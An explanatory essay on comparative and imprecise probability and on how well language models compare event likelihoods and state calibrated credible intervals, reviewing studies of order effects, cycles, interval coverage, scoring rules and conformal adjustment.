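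In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti set out conditions that a sensible ordering should meet. If "A ≥ B" means that A is at least as probable as B, the conditions are:

- For any two events, A ≥ B or B ≥ A, or both.
- If A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.
- Every event is at least as probable as an impossible one, and an impossible event is less probable than a certain one.
- A ≥ B exactly when the part of A outside B is at least as probable as the part of B outside A.

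Under the last condition, quasi-additivity, outcomes that two events share don't affect which event is more probable. Whether "Ann or Bea wins" is more probable than "Ann or Cal wins" depends only on whether Bea is more likely to win than Cal. The condition also rules out ranking "rain and wind" above "rain", because whenever there is rain and wind, there is rain.

Any set of probabilities produces an ordering that meets these conditions. But in 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that an ordering can meet all of them without matching any set of probabilities.

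A race with five runners, A to E, is enough to show this. Give A 1 lottery ticket, B 2, C 5, D 6 and E 10, and order the events by their number of tickets. This creates exactly four ties between events that share no runner. Break them like this:

| Tickets on each side | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A or C wins | D wins |
| 7 | A or D wins | B or C wins |
| 11 | C or D wins | A or E wins |
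| 12 | B or E wins | A, C or D wins |

We settle ties between events that share a runner by removing the shared runners and following the table. The resulting order meets all of de Finetti's conditions. But no probabilities for the runners can make every event on the left more probable than the one beside it, because the two columns always have the same total. A, C and D each appear twice in each column, and B and E each appear once.

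Ibeling and colleagues describe the standard fix, a requirement called finite cancellation that forbids every pair of columns like this, however long. If an ordering of finitely many events also meets this requirement, it matches at least one set of probabilities.

Testing a model only for simple contradictions, such as ranking "rain and wind" above "rain", can therefore miss subtler ones. A better test treats each comparison as an inequality between sums of unknown probabilities and uses a computer to check whether any values satisfy all the inequalities. If none do, the judgements contain a contradiction like the one in the table.

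Even a coherent ordering of events by likelihood usually doesn't determine their exact probabilities. Ibeling and colleagues give the example of an event with probability 2/3 or 3/5. Either way, the event is more probable than its negation, so comparing the two can't show which figure is right. Reference events with agreed probabilities can narrow the range. If a model rates an event as more probable than drawing a winning ticket when 60 out of 100 win, but less probable than when 70 win, its probability for the event lies between 60% and 70%.

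### Should a model be allowed to say "I cannot compare them"?

De Finetti's first condition requires a forecaster to compare the likelihood of every pair of events. This is a strong requirement for pairs such as a coup in one country and a drought in another, where the forecaster may have no basis for ranking either above the other.

Being unable to compare two events is different from judging them equally probable. If a forecaster judges them equal, making one slightly more probable should break the tie. Suppose the first event is a coup, and someone extends it to "a coup, or a win in a lottery with one chance in a million". A forecaster who thought the original events exactly equal must now favour the extended one, provided a lottery win without a coup is possible. A forecaster who couldn't compare the original events will probably still be unable to choose.

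Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, study a logic that allows such gaps. It uses a set of probabilities instead of one, and A counts as at least as probable as B only if every member of the set agrees. If some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds. This logic drops the first condition and also needs a stronger cancellation rule.

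Most experiments with language models don't distinguish between options that are equal and options the model can't compare. Shrivastava and colleagues forced a choice, though they suggest allowing ties in future. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, and a common workaround counts each one as half a win for both sides. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the Davidson model, which adds a parameter for ties. According to the same paper, forcing incompatible preferences into a single scale can distort the ranking. Both ways of handling ties still treat options the model can't compare as equal.

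There is a good case for offering models both answers, because a forced choice can record a preference that the model doesn't have. But a model that declines every comparison never contradicts itself, so researchers would have to report how often it declined alongside how consistent its other answers were. Models may not overuse the option, since GPT-5 rarely declared a tie in Landesberg's test.

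### Order effects

Most evidence on how consistently models compare things comes from judgements of relevance, quality, difficulty or priority, rather than probability. A model that contradicts itself on these might be more or less consistent when comparing probabilities.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, gave four small open-weight models a search query and two passages, one of which people had rated as more relevant. The models had to choose the more relevant passage, then choose again with the order of the passages swapped. Depending on the model and dataset, the choice changed in 24% to 45% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases.

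In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a token probability above 0.95 in both orders, so these probabilities were little help in detecting the contradictions. If they were probabilities that a given passage is more relevant, the model would be putting the same probability both above 95% and below 5%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the same problem in judgements of quality, where a model's probability for one option in one order and its probability for the other option in the reverse order may not add up to 1.

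Larger models also show order effects. In Xiong, Walker and Jiang's test of exam difficulty, the six models chose the same question in both orders for 69% to 86% of pairs. They were no more consistent when the real difference in difficulty was large, although their choices were more accurate. Consistency also predicted accuracy poorly across models. Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders for 82% of pairs on one exam, but only 54% of those choices were right.

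Asking a model to compare two questions in both orders is an easy way to check whether their position affects its choice. Xiong, Walker and Jiang counted contradictory choices as half a win for each question. This keeps a fixed preference for the first or second position from affecting the scores, but it doesn't recover the judgement the model would have made without that bias.

Shrivastava and colleagues don't report how often swapping the questions changed a model's choice, so the size of the order effect on comparisons of confidence is unknown.

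### Cycles

A cycle occurs when a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking can fit all three choices. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional cycles in their confidence comparisons but don't say how many.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first, then counted the cycles in those decisions. If a model has compared every pair, the number of wins for each person is enough to count the cycles, because any three people who don't form a cycle include exactly one who beats the other two. A person with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 groups of three.

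For example, five patients form 10 groups of three. If they have 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, then 6 + 3 = 9 groups have a clear winner and the remaining one is a cycle. The most cycles possible with five patients is five, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles. A judge who chose at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all groups.

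If a model made mistakes only when comparing people close together in the ranking, cycles should become rarer as the list grows, because most groups would contain people who are far apart. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced items. In the real data, the share of groups with cycles stayed roughly constant as they added people, which suggests that inconsistencies also occurred between people far apart in the ranking. Order effects may have contributed. The researchers randomised the order within each pair, so a model that always picked the first person would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random.

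A model with few cycles doesn't necessarily give the same ranking twice. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its rankings agreed best between runs.

Cycles are harder to interpret when a model's choices vary between attempts. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies a condition called weak stochastic transitivity to choices between options. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must also pick A over C at least half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) adds a stricter test for moral judgements, in which the model's choices on every pair must match a single order at least 90% of the time.

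A model can fail the weaker condition even if each of its rankings is consistent. Suppose it ranks three events A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. No single ranking contains a cycle, but the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A two-thirds of the time each. The paper on choices therefore also considers a mixture model, which allows the order to change between attempts as long as each order is free of cycles.

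### Evidence on probability itself

The closest evidence on event probabilities comes from numerical estimates rather than direct comparisons. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, for the probabilities of events whose correct order was fixed in advance by a "dose-response" rule. The models reversed that order in 28% to 33% of English pairs. Because the rates are so similar across models, some of the expected orders may be questionable. A model may also reverse an order when it estimates each probability separately but get it right in a direct comparison.

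Comparing the token probabilities of two sentences isn't a good substitute for asking which event is more probable. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that they don't reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. It discusses earlier tests with sentences such as "she filled up an old sweater with leaves", which is odd but possible, and the same sentence with "water" in place of "leaves", which is impossible. Token probabilities partly reflect how closely words are related, so an impossible event described in familiar terms can get a higher probability than a possible one described in unusual terms.

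## Ranges for unknown quantities

When the answer to a question is a number, such as a price or a population, a model can express its uncertainty as a credible interval, a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. Papers on language models often call these ranges "confidence intervals" or "prediction intervals". *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence intervals" but explains in an appendix that it means credible intervals, because the ranges describe the model's own belief. Ranges for a probability itself, such as 70% to 90%, raise different problems because nobody can look up the true value.

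### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% ranges for 100 questions, about 90 of them should contain the answer. Lower coverage means the ranges are too narrow for the model's errors. But coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A model could reach 90% by answering "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions out of ten and giving an obviously wrong range for the tenth.

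The Winkler interval score therefore penalises width as well as misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

Here α is the probability left outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90% range, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 8. A 90% range of 2 to 6 has a width of 4 and misses by 2, so it scores 4 + 20 × 2 = 44. A 90% range of 1 to 9 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 8. If the true value were 5, both ranges would contain it, and the narrower one would score better, with 4 against 8.

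The size of the penalty makes this a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by one unit always loses 1 point, but it avoids losing 20 points if the true value is above the new end. The change is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a value is more than 1 in 20. The best upper end is the value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding, and by the same reasoning, the best lower end is the value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

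Questions about large quantities can dominate an average of these scores. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by using logarithms, so that the score depends on ratios. If the true value is 8, the range of 2 to 6 scores ln(6/2) + 20 × ln(8/6) = 6.85. A range of 2,000 to 6,000 with a true value of 8,000 scores the same. This version works only for positive quantities.

### Nesting

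A model's 99% range should contain its 90% range for the same quantity. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) calls this property nesting and notes that some statistical methods lack it.

If credible intervals leave equal probability on each side, a model's 90% range must lie inside its 99% range. Suppose a model gives 1865 to 1873 as its 90% range for the opening of the Suez Canal, and 1867 to 1880 as its 99% range. These ranges contradict each other, because the first implies a 5% chance that the canal opened before 1865, while the second implies only a 0.5% chance that it opened before 1867. If the model may leave unequal probabilities on the two sides, the ranges can be consistent. A fair test of nesting should therefore specify equal tails, for example by using the 5th and 95th percentiles for the 90% range.

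### How often the ranges contain the answer

Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from questions in a school science contest. Fermi questions call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten (10 to the power of 13 for the pennies). The researchers gave 500 of these questions to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models had to answer with ranges that began and ended at whole powers of ten. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time.

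The table shows coverage for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at three requested levels.

| Requested level | Ranges the model stated | Ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more certainty barely changed how often the stated ranges contained the true value. The 90% ranges contained it for 63% of questions, and the 95% ranges for 59%. If both figures cover the same questions, the 95% range must have failed to contain the whole 90% range on at least roughly 4% of them. The researchers requested each level separately, with some randomness in the replies, so ordinary variation may explain some of these cases.

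For the last column, the researchers asked for a single power of ten and looked at the probabilities of the possible replies. They collected powers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the requested level. The resulting ranges contained the answer much more often, so the token probabilities covered plausible values that the stated ranges left out. But at the 90% level the interval score was worse (33.3 compared with 27.9), because the penalty for the extra width was larger than the reduction in penalties for missed answers. At the 99% level the score was better (191 compared with 238).

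The requirement to use whole powers of ten should have helped the models, because the shortest range with at least a 90% chance of being right usually has a chance above 90%. The answer key may have hurt them, because its entries are estimates, such as 10^11 pounds for the weight of all ants. Even a few bad entries would keep a perfect forecaster below 99%, but about a third would have to be wrong to explain the whole shortfall.

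More recent models do better on forecasts, but their ranges still miss the true value too often. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about later events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and let them search an archive of earlier news articles. Coverage was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest of the 11. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than their predecessors.

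The researchers also asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The models widened their ranges at higher levels, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. Naming a level still helped, as GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't specify one.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) report the lowest coverage in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, was between 9% and 44%. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

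### Does more reasoning help?

Hobor and colleagues ran nine of their models at different levels of reasoning effort. Across these models, higher effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly change coverage or accuracy. Results for individual models are hard to interpret because the set of answered questions changed with effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner answered every question at high effort, but at low effort it gave no usable answer to 89% of them, mostly because it used up its allowance of reasoning text.

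Qin and Andriushchenko found more benefit from higher effort on their forecasting questions. Between low and high effort, coverage rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at medium effort and was slightly lower at high effort than at low. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than noise.

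### How much depends on the question

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies. Its 95% ranges covered 43% of Hobor and colleagues' statistics, while its 90% ranges covered up to 73% of Qin and Andriushchenko's outcomes. Since the model was the same and the requested level was lower in the second study, the higher coverage must come from differences in the questions, background information and wording. For the same reason, the low figures in Hobor and colleagues' study don't show that newer models are worse at setting ranges than the older ones in FermiEval.

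Wording may be a large part of the problem. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population percentage, but statisticians also use that phrase for a survey's margin of error. If 20% of 2,000 respondents smoke, that margin is about 1.8 points either way. A model that interpreted the question this way would give a narrow range that left out its uncertainty about the 20% figure itself. Some questions were also vague, such as one that asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cut-off.

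A model can also be wrong about a whole subject. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. When estimates are too low, the ranges around them will often fall below the true values.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a more careful prompt, instructing models to express their uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. They tested six models on 178 statistics they computed from public data, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such specific figures are unlikely to appear in training data.

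Each model gave a full probability distribution instead of a single range, choosing a shape such as a bell curve and setting its centre and spread. Statisticians call such a distribution a prior when it expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. On a bell curve, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. By this test, the models were overconfident about company finances and health but underconfident about the job market.

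The job-market and health questions draw on two of the datasets that Hobor and colleagues used, but their study found that ranges were too narrow across all subjects. The contrast suggests that how researchers ask a question matters as well as its subject, although the models and exact statistics also differed. Within *OpenEstimate*, however, asking GPT-4o and o4-mini for five percentiles instead of the parameters of a curve had no substantial effect on the results.

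The priors contained some useful information. Renda and colleagues compared them with estimates from five randomly chosen records, such as five patients or five job advertisements. The prior from o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of the job-market ones.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found even larger differences between questions. They asked models for the coefficients in a regression, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, such as how much floor area contributes to a predicted house price. Depending on the problem, the models' 95% ranges contained from 10% to 100% of the coefficients. These percentages are coarse because no problem had more than ten coefficients.

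Much of the error came from estimating the wrong quantity. A regression coefficient gives the effect of one feature when the others stay fixed, but the models tended to estimate the effect without holding the others fixed. For example, houses with more bathrooms cost more partly because they are larger, so the effect of an extra bathroom is smaller among houses of equal size. A range for the wrong quantity can miss the coefficient even if the model's information about the housing market is accurate.

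### Judging a range instead of choosing one

Researchers can also fix the width of a range and ask how likely the range is to contain the true value. In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age. Each model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the results don't depend on how long particular people happened to live.

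For the 1-year margin, models stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The same hard-easy pattern appears when models state confidence in ordinary answers.

The five reasoning models estimated the probabilities more accurately than the six chat models. Across all the margins, the reasoning models stated an average of 53.5%, close to the true 54.2%, and their stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. The chat models stated an average of 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%, and their correlation was 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 hardly changed its confidence as the margin widened. The life tables may have been in some models' training data, which would make this task easier than most estimation tasks.

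Models were underconfident about the 20-year margin, although the ranges they chose themselves in other studies were too narrow. On average, they gave an 80.5% probability to ranges that contained 92% of lifespans. They would have to widen these ranges further to reach a stated 90%, which would make them too wide. Either the format or the subject could explain the difference, and asking the same models for 90% ranges of lifespans would help to separate the two.

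People tend to be more overconfident when they produce a range than when they judge the probability of a range they are given. *CogBias* (2026) summarises psychological research on overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's beliefs. People often show it by giving ranges that are too narrow. The paper cites 1999 work by Klayman and colleagues in which the format of the question affected how overconfident people were. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, but it too had the models produce ranges for a confidence level set in the prompt.

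Small samples could explain why producing a range is harder than judging one. Suppose someone remembers five comparable values and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. A sixth value from the same source will fall inside that range only 67% of the time, so the range is too narrow. If someone else supplies a range in advance, the share of the five remembered values inside it will on average match the true share.

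No study seems to have tested this difference directly on language models. LifeEval comes close, but each model supplied the centre of its own range and the researchers set only the width. The nearest evidence on ownership is Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

A direct test would be to ask a model for 90% ranges, then show it the same ranges in new chats and ask how likely each one is to contain the true value. Suppose 60% of the ranges do. If the model rates them at about 60%, the problem is in how it produces ranges. If it still rates them at 90%, its underlying estimates are overconfident too. Presenting some ranges as the model's own and others as the user's would measure how much its ratings depend on whose ranges it is told they are.

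### The perception tunnel

To explain why coverage stays flat when the requested level rises, Epstein and colleagues suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that the model uses only one slice of it in each reply and treats that slice as the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, and its position varies at random between replies. They call this the perception tunnel.

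If the full distribution is accurate, a 90% range contains 90% of the slice, so its real coverage is 0.9 × β. With a β of 0.65, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges would produce coverage of 58.5%, 62% and 64%. GPT-4o mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. Under this hypothesis, coverage couldn't exceed 65% even if the request were for a 100% range.

Researchers could test a second prediction of the hypothesis more easily by asking for the same 90% range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. With a β of 0.65, the slices start anywhere between the 0th and 35th percentiles of the full distribution. The lower ends are 5% of the way into each slice, so they fall between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. The 5th percentile of these lower ends is at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is where the lower end of a 90% range should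 be.

Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β, so pooling should correct the ranges without an answer key. They don't report testing this. The hypothesis would be doubtful if replies to the same question hardly varied, or if the pooled ranges were as narrow as the individual ones.

Zou and Liu's results count against the idea that each reply uses a randomly placed slice of the full distribution, at least for regression coefficients. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the same estimates 20 times, and the average was no closer to the truth than a single reply. Errors in different replies had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, and errors from Google's and Anthropic's models were almost as similar. If the slices were placed randomly, some of these errors should have cancelled out. The test isn't decisive, because Zou and Liu averaged the central estimates instead of pooling the ends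 of the ranges. Replies could also use random slices of a full distribution that has a larger error of its own, which pooling wouldn't remove.

Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix that reasoning may narrow the possibilities a model considers. Once a model has written down one set of assumptions, it may treat them as settled and ignore others. If so, more reasoning might produce narrower ranges, but Hobor and colleagues found wider ranges at higher reasoning effort. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because longer reasoning may also lead a model to consider several sets of assumptions.

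### Conformal adjustment

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects ranges using questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. The model gives a range for each of n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, researchers measure how far the answer lies outside the range. If it lies inside, they record the distance to the nearest end as a negative number.
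3. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position p × (n + 1), rounded up, where p is the desired coverage.
4. They move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount.

Suppose the numbers for nine questions are −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the target is 80%. The position is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth number is 4. Widening a new range of 10 to 14 by 4 at each end gives 6 to 18.

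The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. In the first eight places, its number is no larger than the eighth known number, so the widened range contains the answer. The guarantee fails if the new questions differ systematically from the known ones.

On FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the requested level for all the models. It also improved the average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59% for 99% ranges.

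Hobor and colleagues ask about quantities of very different sizes, so they multiply the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount. For each question with a known answer, they divide the error of the model's best estimate by the width of its range, then use these ratios to choose a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, an estimate of 20 with a range of 18 to 22 becomes 20 ± 12, or 8 to 32. The new range is six times as wide as the original because it extends three original widths on each side of the estimate. They report typical multipliers of 2 to 5 and conclude that ranges must become 2 to 5 times wider, but their formula makes ranges 4 to 10 times as wide.

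The recommended minimum of 15 known questions is also too low for 95% ranges. The position would be 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, which rounds up to 16, but there are only 15 numbers. The guarantee requires at least 19 known questions.

Even with enough questions, the guarantee applies to the whole pool and not to each kind of question within it. Suppose a model's estimates are almost exact for half of the questions and guesses for the rest, but its ranges all have the same width. After the adjustment, coverage could be 100% on the first half and 80% on the second, which averages 90%. Ranges for the second half would then miss the true answer 20% of the time instead of the stated 10%, while ranges for the first half would be wider than necessary.

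Conformal adjustment would reach 90% coverage even for a model that produced random numbers, although the ranges would be enormous. Its success therefore doesn't confirm Hobor and colleagues' conclusion that a model's overconfidence is systematic. Qin and Andriushchenko leave the method out of their test because it corrects a model's ranges from outside instead of measuring whether the model can produce good ranges itself.

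If a model's ranges reflect how doubtful its answers are, they should be wider when its errors are larger. All 11 models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested showed this pattern, but the method could have produced it even if the widths had nothing to do with the errors. The researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value, so a small true value makes both ratios large. Renda and colleagues found that a model's stated spread was a good guide to its accuracy on health statistics, but not necessarily on company finances or jobs.

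### Reading the spread from inside a model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, may contain information about its uncertainty. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for this information in Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, while it predicted the next value in a series of numbers. They sampled 100 predictions for each series, then trained a probe, a small separate network, to estimate percentiles of those samples from activations computed before the model generated any digits.

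On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real data, such as records of births and air passengers, they contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to the probe, and 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

These percentages measure how well the probe predicts the model's own samples, not how often the probe's ranges contain the true next value. If the samples cluster around a wrong number, an accurate probe will give a narrow range around that number. The probe may also infer a wide spread by recognising a noisy series in the activations, whether or not the model uses that information.

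Piskorz and colleagues didn't ask the model to state ranges, so their experiment can't show whether its stated ranges would have left out part of the spread that the probe detected. GPT-4o mini's results on FermiEval suggest that this can happen, since ranges derived from its token probabilities had much higher coverage than the ranges it stated.

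## Ranges for probabilities

A range for the probability of a single event, such as "between 30% and 60%" for rain tomorrow, cannot be checked against a true value the way a credible interval can, because the only thing we can observe is whether it rains. Philosophers and statisticians study such ranges as "imprecise probability".

### Where a range comes from

A forecaster who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin they know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how ranges can distinguish the two cases. The forecaster can give exactly 50% for the fair coin and 0% to 100% for the other, which could be weighted to land heads anywhere from never to always.

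Partial knowledge gives a narrower range. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a blue ball could be anything from 0% to 70%. If a trustworthy friend says the urn holds 30 to 60 blue balls, the range narrows to 30% to 60%.

Even when two events have exact probabilities, the probability of both may be known only as a range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a train strike and a 60% chance of snow on the same day, but doesn't know whether the two are connected. The probability of both can't exceed 60%, the lower of the two figures. It must be at least 30%, because 70% and 60% add up to 130% and the extra 30% has to be overlap. To give a single figure, the forecaster would have to assume something about the connection. For example, 42% would be correct if there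 were none.

A person may also give a range because they don't have time to work out an exact probability. Lyon's example is someone with five seconds to say how likely 1,000 fair coin tosses are to produce 425 heads, a question that has an exact answer. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished such cases from those in which a credence, or degree of belief, has no exact value to report. A language model might give a range for either reason, or because it is imitating the way cautious people write.

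### Lower and upper probabilities

The two ends of an event's probability range are called its lower and upper probabilities. The usual definition starts with a set of probability functions, each of which gives every event an exact probability and obeys the laws of probability. Philosophers call this a credal set and often picture it as a committee whose members all have precise opinions. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. If rain has a range of 30% to 60%, "no rain" must have a range of 40% to 70%, because the member that gives rain the highest probability gives "no rain" the lowest, and vice versa.

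In terms of bets, a person's lower probability for an event is the highest price they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and their upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

The set contains more information than the ranges. For the unknown coin, "heads on the next toss" and "heads on the next two tosses" both get a range of 0% to 100%. The ranges alone don't show that every committee member thinks the first is at least as likely as the second.

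A possibility measure gives every answer a score from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and at least one answer must score 1. A group of answers gets the highest score of any answer in it, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the possible opening years of the Suez Canal are 1869 (score 1), 1870 (0.4) and 1859 (0.2). Each year's score is its upper probability, and its lower probability is 1 minus the highest score among the other years. The ranges are then 60% to 100% for 1869, 0% to 40% for 1870 and 0% to 20% for 1859. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a top score of 1 ensures that at least one ordinary set of probabilities fits such ranges.

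### The case for ranges

The main argument for ranges is that a single number shows which way the evidence points but not how much evidence there is. Defenders of exact probabilities answer that new evidence reveals the difference, because it changes the forecast for an untested coin much more than the forecast for a well-tested one. This answer works only if we can observe how the forecaster reacts. Someone who reads "50%" in a chatbot's reply can't see how the model would react to new evidence, so a range could be useful to that reader even if exact probabilities are enough to describe beliefs.

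Ranges also let a forecaster suspend judgement. A forecaster with an exact probability must find at least one side of any bet acceptable, since if they expect to lose money by buying it, they expect to make money by selling it. If a bet pays $1 when the event happens and is priced at 45 cents, a forecaster with a range of 30% to 60% can refuse both to buy and to sell it.

Some people's choices seem to make sense only if their probabilities are ranges. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No exact probabilities fit both choices. Both choices make sense for someone who gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and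 blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and who dislikes unknown odds. This evidence is disputed. Some experiments find the pattern less common than is usually thought, and people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has chosen the mix of blue and yellow balls to make them lose.

### Objections and replies

Ranges can widen when evidence arrives, which statisticians call dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads moves from exactly 50% to the probability of the statement, which is anywhere from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation lands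 facing up. White argues that if you know your range will be 0% to 100% whatever you see, you should already hold that range.

Defenders reply that no committee member reasons badly. A member who thinks the statement is 80% likely will consider heads 80% likely after one result and 20% likely after the other, and these average 50%. Ten people with different opinions of the statement would also disagree about heads after seeing the coin, and each would be reasonable. This defends the reasoning well, but the example still shows that a wide range doesn't always mean little evidence.

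Another objection is that someone who starts with 0% to 100% can never learn. The standard method updates each committee member separately, so members at 0% and 100% never move, and the others continue to fill the space between them. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this and pointed out that a nearly complete range doesn't have the problem. Starting from 1% to 99%, five observations that are each ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true would raise the lower end to 99.9%. But no evidence favours starting at 1% over 0.1%, and one reason for using ranges was to avoid arbitrary numbers. Lyon suggests that a person with no evidence should have no credence, not even a range.

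Adam Elga, another philosopher, objects that ranges lead to bad decisions. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and someone offers you two bets in turn. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The expected value of each bet is anywhere from −$10 to $15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5. Critics of Elga found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both, and he acknowledged this in a correction. Other defenders of ranges think that this rule leads to poor decisions in other cases and that refusing both bets can be legitimate.

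Ranges also have exact ends, and someone who can't justify 45% over 46% may not be able to justify a lower end of 30% over 31%. Lyon replies that a range is an imperfect model of a vague opinion. He quotes David Christensen's comparison with a lake. The lake has no exact edge, but the latitudes of its northern and southern ends still describe its location better than a single latitude does.

### When ranges fit together

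If exactly one of several answers is right, their lower probabilities must total at most 1 and their upper probabilities at least 1. Otherwise, no choice of one probability from each range can total 1.

Ranges can pass both tests and still contain values that are impossible given the others.

| Answer | Stated range | Most that the other lower ends leave | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–0.9 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
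| B | 0.3–0.4 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| C | 0.1–0.2 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |

The lower ends total 0.9 and the upper ends 1.5, so both sums pass. But A can't have a probability of 0.9, because B and C need at least 0.4 between them. Two further conditions, which apply to every answer, rule out such cases:

upper end + all the other lower ends ≤ 1

lower end + all the other upper ends ≥ 1

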